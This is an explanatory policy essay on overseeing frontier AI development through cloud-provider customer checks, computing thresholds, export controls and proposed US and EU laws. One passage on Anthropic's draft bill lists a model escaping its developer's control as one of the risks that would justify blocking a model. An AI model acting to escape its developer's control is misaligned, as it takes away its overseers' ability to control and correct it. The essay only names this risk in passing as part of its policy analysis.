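*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers vet the few customers that use enough computing to train a frontier model, much as banks check who their customers are and airlines verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to board them. A provider would protect customers' models from theft, keep records of large training runs, check what customers tell the government, and cut off a customer that broke the rules.

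Suppose a developer must report any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations (an operation is one multiplication or addition), and a company rents 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a cloud provider for 90 days. The provider confirms the customer's identity and ownership, then calculates the most computing it could have used. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 30,000 of them running at full speed for 90 days would do about 2.3 × 10²⁶. But chips rarely run at full speed, and at 40% of it the total would be about 9.3 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold.

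A cloud provider can look for signs of a large training run without reading the customer's code or data. Chips have built-in counters that record how much work they do, and the provider can measure electricity use and the traffic between machines. Constant heavy traffic among thousands of chips suggests a single training run, whereas answering users' questions is split into many small jobs. If the figures suggest a run above the reporting threshold and the customer has not reported one, the provider alerts the regulator. The regulator can then investigate and, if the law allows, order the provider to close the account.

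Heim and colleagues think most of this is feasible with data that providers already collect for billing and maintenance. But a provider can't tell what data a model learned from, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's files. Some newer chips have a protected area that might let a developer prove one such fact without revealing anything else, though in 2024 this was still mostly research. With the checkpoint, a regulator could learn who is training large models and roughly how large they are, but would still need evaluators to find out whether the models are dangerous.

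### The American customer-identification rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that, according to the law firm Baker Botts, would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records, and tell the government when a foreign person trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Commerce Secretary was to decide later how large a model had to be for the reporting requirement to apply.

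The Commerce Department's proposed rule on customer checks by cloud providers has stalled. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces it to two executive orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not finalised. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from an identity-checking company, describes the final rule as still to come in 2026. It also reports that the department has since added customer checks to its export licences for advanced AI chips.

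The proposed rule covered only foreign customers, so even if finalized it would not have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic. Under the 2023 order, American developers reported their own large training runs, and the order did not provide for anyone to check the reports. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to check domestic developers too.

### What a computing threshold catches

Computing thresholds have lasted better than the plan to have cloud providers check them. Under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, kept the 10²⁶ figure from the revoked US executive order. Regulators in both places rely on the developer's own count.

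American lawmakers have also added revenue tests. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, state laws use revenue only to identify "large" frontier developers, which have extra duties. A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have excluded any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. ArcaMax reports that the draft's main requirements would have applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

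If an H100 runs at 40% of full speed and costs $3 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $210 million and 10²⁵ cost roughly $21 million. MiniMax, the Chinese developer, spent about $32 million on its final training runs over a year, which would buy about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations at the same prices. Even if MiniMax had spent all of it on a single model, that model would have been somewhat above the European threshold and far below the American one.

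A threshold therefore catches the leaders but tends to miss developers that stay close behind by distilling other companies' models. Lowering it would catch more of them, but it would also catch universities and companies whose models are nowhere near dangerous. Heim and colleagues recommend constantly revising thresholds as training gets more efficient and adding other signs of risk, such as the type of training data. Under a revenue test, a start-up with rich investors and no sales could train a frontier model and still escape the heavier duties.

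### Weak points

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which together had about half of the five largest developers' computing capacity at the end of 2025, train mostly on their own machines. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company supplies to itself, so that companies couldn't avoid them by using their own data centres. But the company would then be checking itself, so a regulator would need its own inspectors.

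OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from companies that own shares in them. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting".

Suppose Amazon discovered that Anthropic had hidden a training run, and that reporting it would cost Amazon a year of Anthropic's minimum payments, about $11 billion. If Amazon's silence had a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, the fine would have to exceed $110 billion to make reporting cheaper. That is more than a tenth of Amazon's annual worldwide sales. Amazon might well report anyway, because it has a reputation to protect and its employees might talk, but a fine alone would not guarantee it. Heim and colleagues suggest outside checks, a whistleblower scheme and licences for cloud providers. They would also consider using antitrust law against the closest partnerships, which people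 who hold the entrenchment view want for other reasons.

A cloud provider sees only the work on its own machines. When OpenAI used only Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft could see nearly all of its work, but was also its largest investor. Now that both leading developers use several clouds, each provider knows less about its customer and is less able to protect it.

A developer could also split a large training run among providers to keep each part below the threshold. Heim and colleagues thought this impractical because a next-generation model usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so the developer would need more than ten suppliers with enough chips. Anthropic already has contracts with at least seven suppliers, but splitting a run among them would still be slow because the chips have to exchange results constantly. A regulator that wants to know a developer's total computing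 use should collect the records itself, since rival providers that share customer information could face antitrust problems.

**Training abroad.** A frontier developer can copy its data to another country for a trivial sum, so the location of the chips matters far more than the location of the data. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar oversight. The United States has not settled on such a policy. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which limited AI technology exports worldwide. It later rescinded the rule, partly because of friction with countries in the "second tier", according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the department sent a replacement for White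 House review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later.

Export controls also depend on knowing where chips end up. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December 2026 at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through the company Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing of any diversion.

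Most of the world's new AI computing is in the United States, so American law can apply to most frontier training. The UK can only restrict what companies sell to people in the UK. It cannot, for example, close a customer's account at a data centre in Texas.

**Confidentiality.** Competitors would want to know when a developer trains and how much computing it uses. Anthropic already worries that its suppliers could learn about its business, and a duty to monitor customers would give those suppliers a reason to look more closely. A European business might also avoid an American provider that reports to the US government, which in 2022 used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to hand over data from more than 42,000 accounts. Europe's top court has twice struck down agreements that let companies move personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues would limit the monitoring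 duty to customers with very large workloads, and suggest that providers could report to the government only when they suspect a breach.

### Governments that need the companies

Regulators may hesitate to use even strong powers against a company their government depends on. The evidence is a few cases, most of which have more than one explanation.

In January 2025 the UK government, which wanted investment and was pressing regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, formerly of Amazon. That September, Microsoft promised to spend $30 billion in the UK over about four years. These events make the CMA's choice of voluntary commitments on cloud services six months later look bad, but Gurr had stood aside, and the case on Microsoft's business software soon followed. A government also gains little by being lenient in return for a pledge, since the company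 can drop part of it, as Microsoft did with the Essex data centre.

Governments also have leverage as customers. In 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures.

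The government had the leverage to threaten Anthropic because three other developers were ready to supply it. Even so, Trump gave the department six months to phase Claude out. The government was also using its leverage to remove a restriction on AI, so a regulator with power over a developer will not necessarily use it to improve safety.

Regulators and legislators also depend on the companies' technical knowledge, as the House of Commons committee found when it asked for METR's unredacted report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed American framework, points out that compulsory testing can work only if the government's testing centre, CAISI, has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could run the tests itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a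 new private industry would. Paying 50 people what OpenAI pays its junior researchers would cost about $17.5 million a year. A government could easily afford that, but civil-service pay rules may not allow such salaries.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Lobbying gives the companies another way to shape the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The government could not have blocked a model likely to enable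 a cyberattack that caused $800 million in damage but hurt nobody. Developers could have paid their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and the bill would have overridden some state laws.

Anthropic said the draft contained "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The criticism is fair on the power to block models, but the draft would have made evaluators report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, which no federal law requires.

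Congress has not followed Anthropic's lead so far. The proposals released over the next seven weeks would give the government more power and leave stronger state laws in place. Companies may still benefit from the delay, since none of the proposals is law yet.

### Comparing the powers

Competition authorities can impose the largest fines, but only to enforce competition rules. The UK can also fine a company with strategic market status up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking a conduct requirement.

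| Tool | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest power | Effect on a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act | In force; AWS and Azure have until June 2027 to comply | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | None |
| UK conduct requirements | No designation for cloud services | Rules written for one company, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Outside verification, and a power to block models | Government could block it, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
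| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Licensing of advanced models | Developer could not release it without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards and limits on the pace of development | Government could block it, and would test it even before internal use |

The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's turnover, which for Amazon would be roughly $72 billion. The Commission's first fines under the Act, in April 2025, were much smaller, at €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, each about 0.15% of the company's turnover. At that rate, Amazon would pay about $1 billion. The Commission can also order changes to a product, which may worry these companies more than the fines do.

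The EU also regulates the models themselves. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion, which is less than it spends on computing in three weeks. The Commission can also make a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU, which would do much more harm than a fine to a company that wants European customers.

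The American proposals go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and give the government the power to block dangerous models. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let CAISI require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or on the computing and other resources that go into them, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

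Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Anthropic's annualized revenue recently grew 65-fold in about that time, so the developers the Act eventually covers might look very different from today's. The text is also unfinished. In November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quoted Don Beyer, a sponsor, as still asking experts for comments. Only one Republican, Celeste Maloy, has signed on.

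The FRONTIER Act, the mildest of the three, grew out of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that draft could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill that, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, would override only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill with her, has not formally backed the revision.

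For now, American oversight depends largely on pressure from the White House, which has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. A president could not drop a law as easily as Trump dropped the 2023 order.

### When a few companies are easier to regulate

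Rules are easier to write and enforce when they cover only a few companies. Scott Franklin, an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended it as applying only to a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An agency could also put a team inside each of them, which it could hardly do with fifty.

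An industry with few firms is also better at resisting regulation. Suppose a new rule would cost AI developers $4 billion in total, and a $50 million lobbying campaign would cut its chance of passing by ten percentage points, saving the industry an expected $400 million. With four developers of equal size, each would gain $100 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. With twenty, each would gain only $20 million, so several would have to agree to share the cost.

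Concentration therefore helps a regulator that has its own experts, a legal right to inspect, and a penalty it is willing to use, but hurts one that has to ask the companies for information and whose government can't do without them. Governments are in a better position with model developers than with cloud providers, because models are easier to replace. The Defense Department had six months to replace Claude and could turn to several other models. Changing cloud provider can take a large organisation more than a year, and there are fewer providers to choose from. Cloud lock-in weakens oversight when the government is itself a customer, because it can fine its provider but can't credibly threaten to leave.
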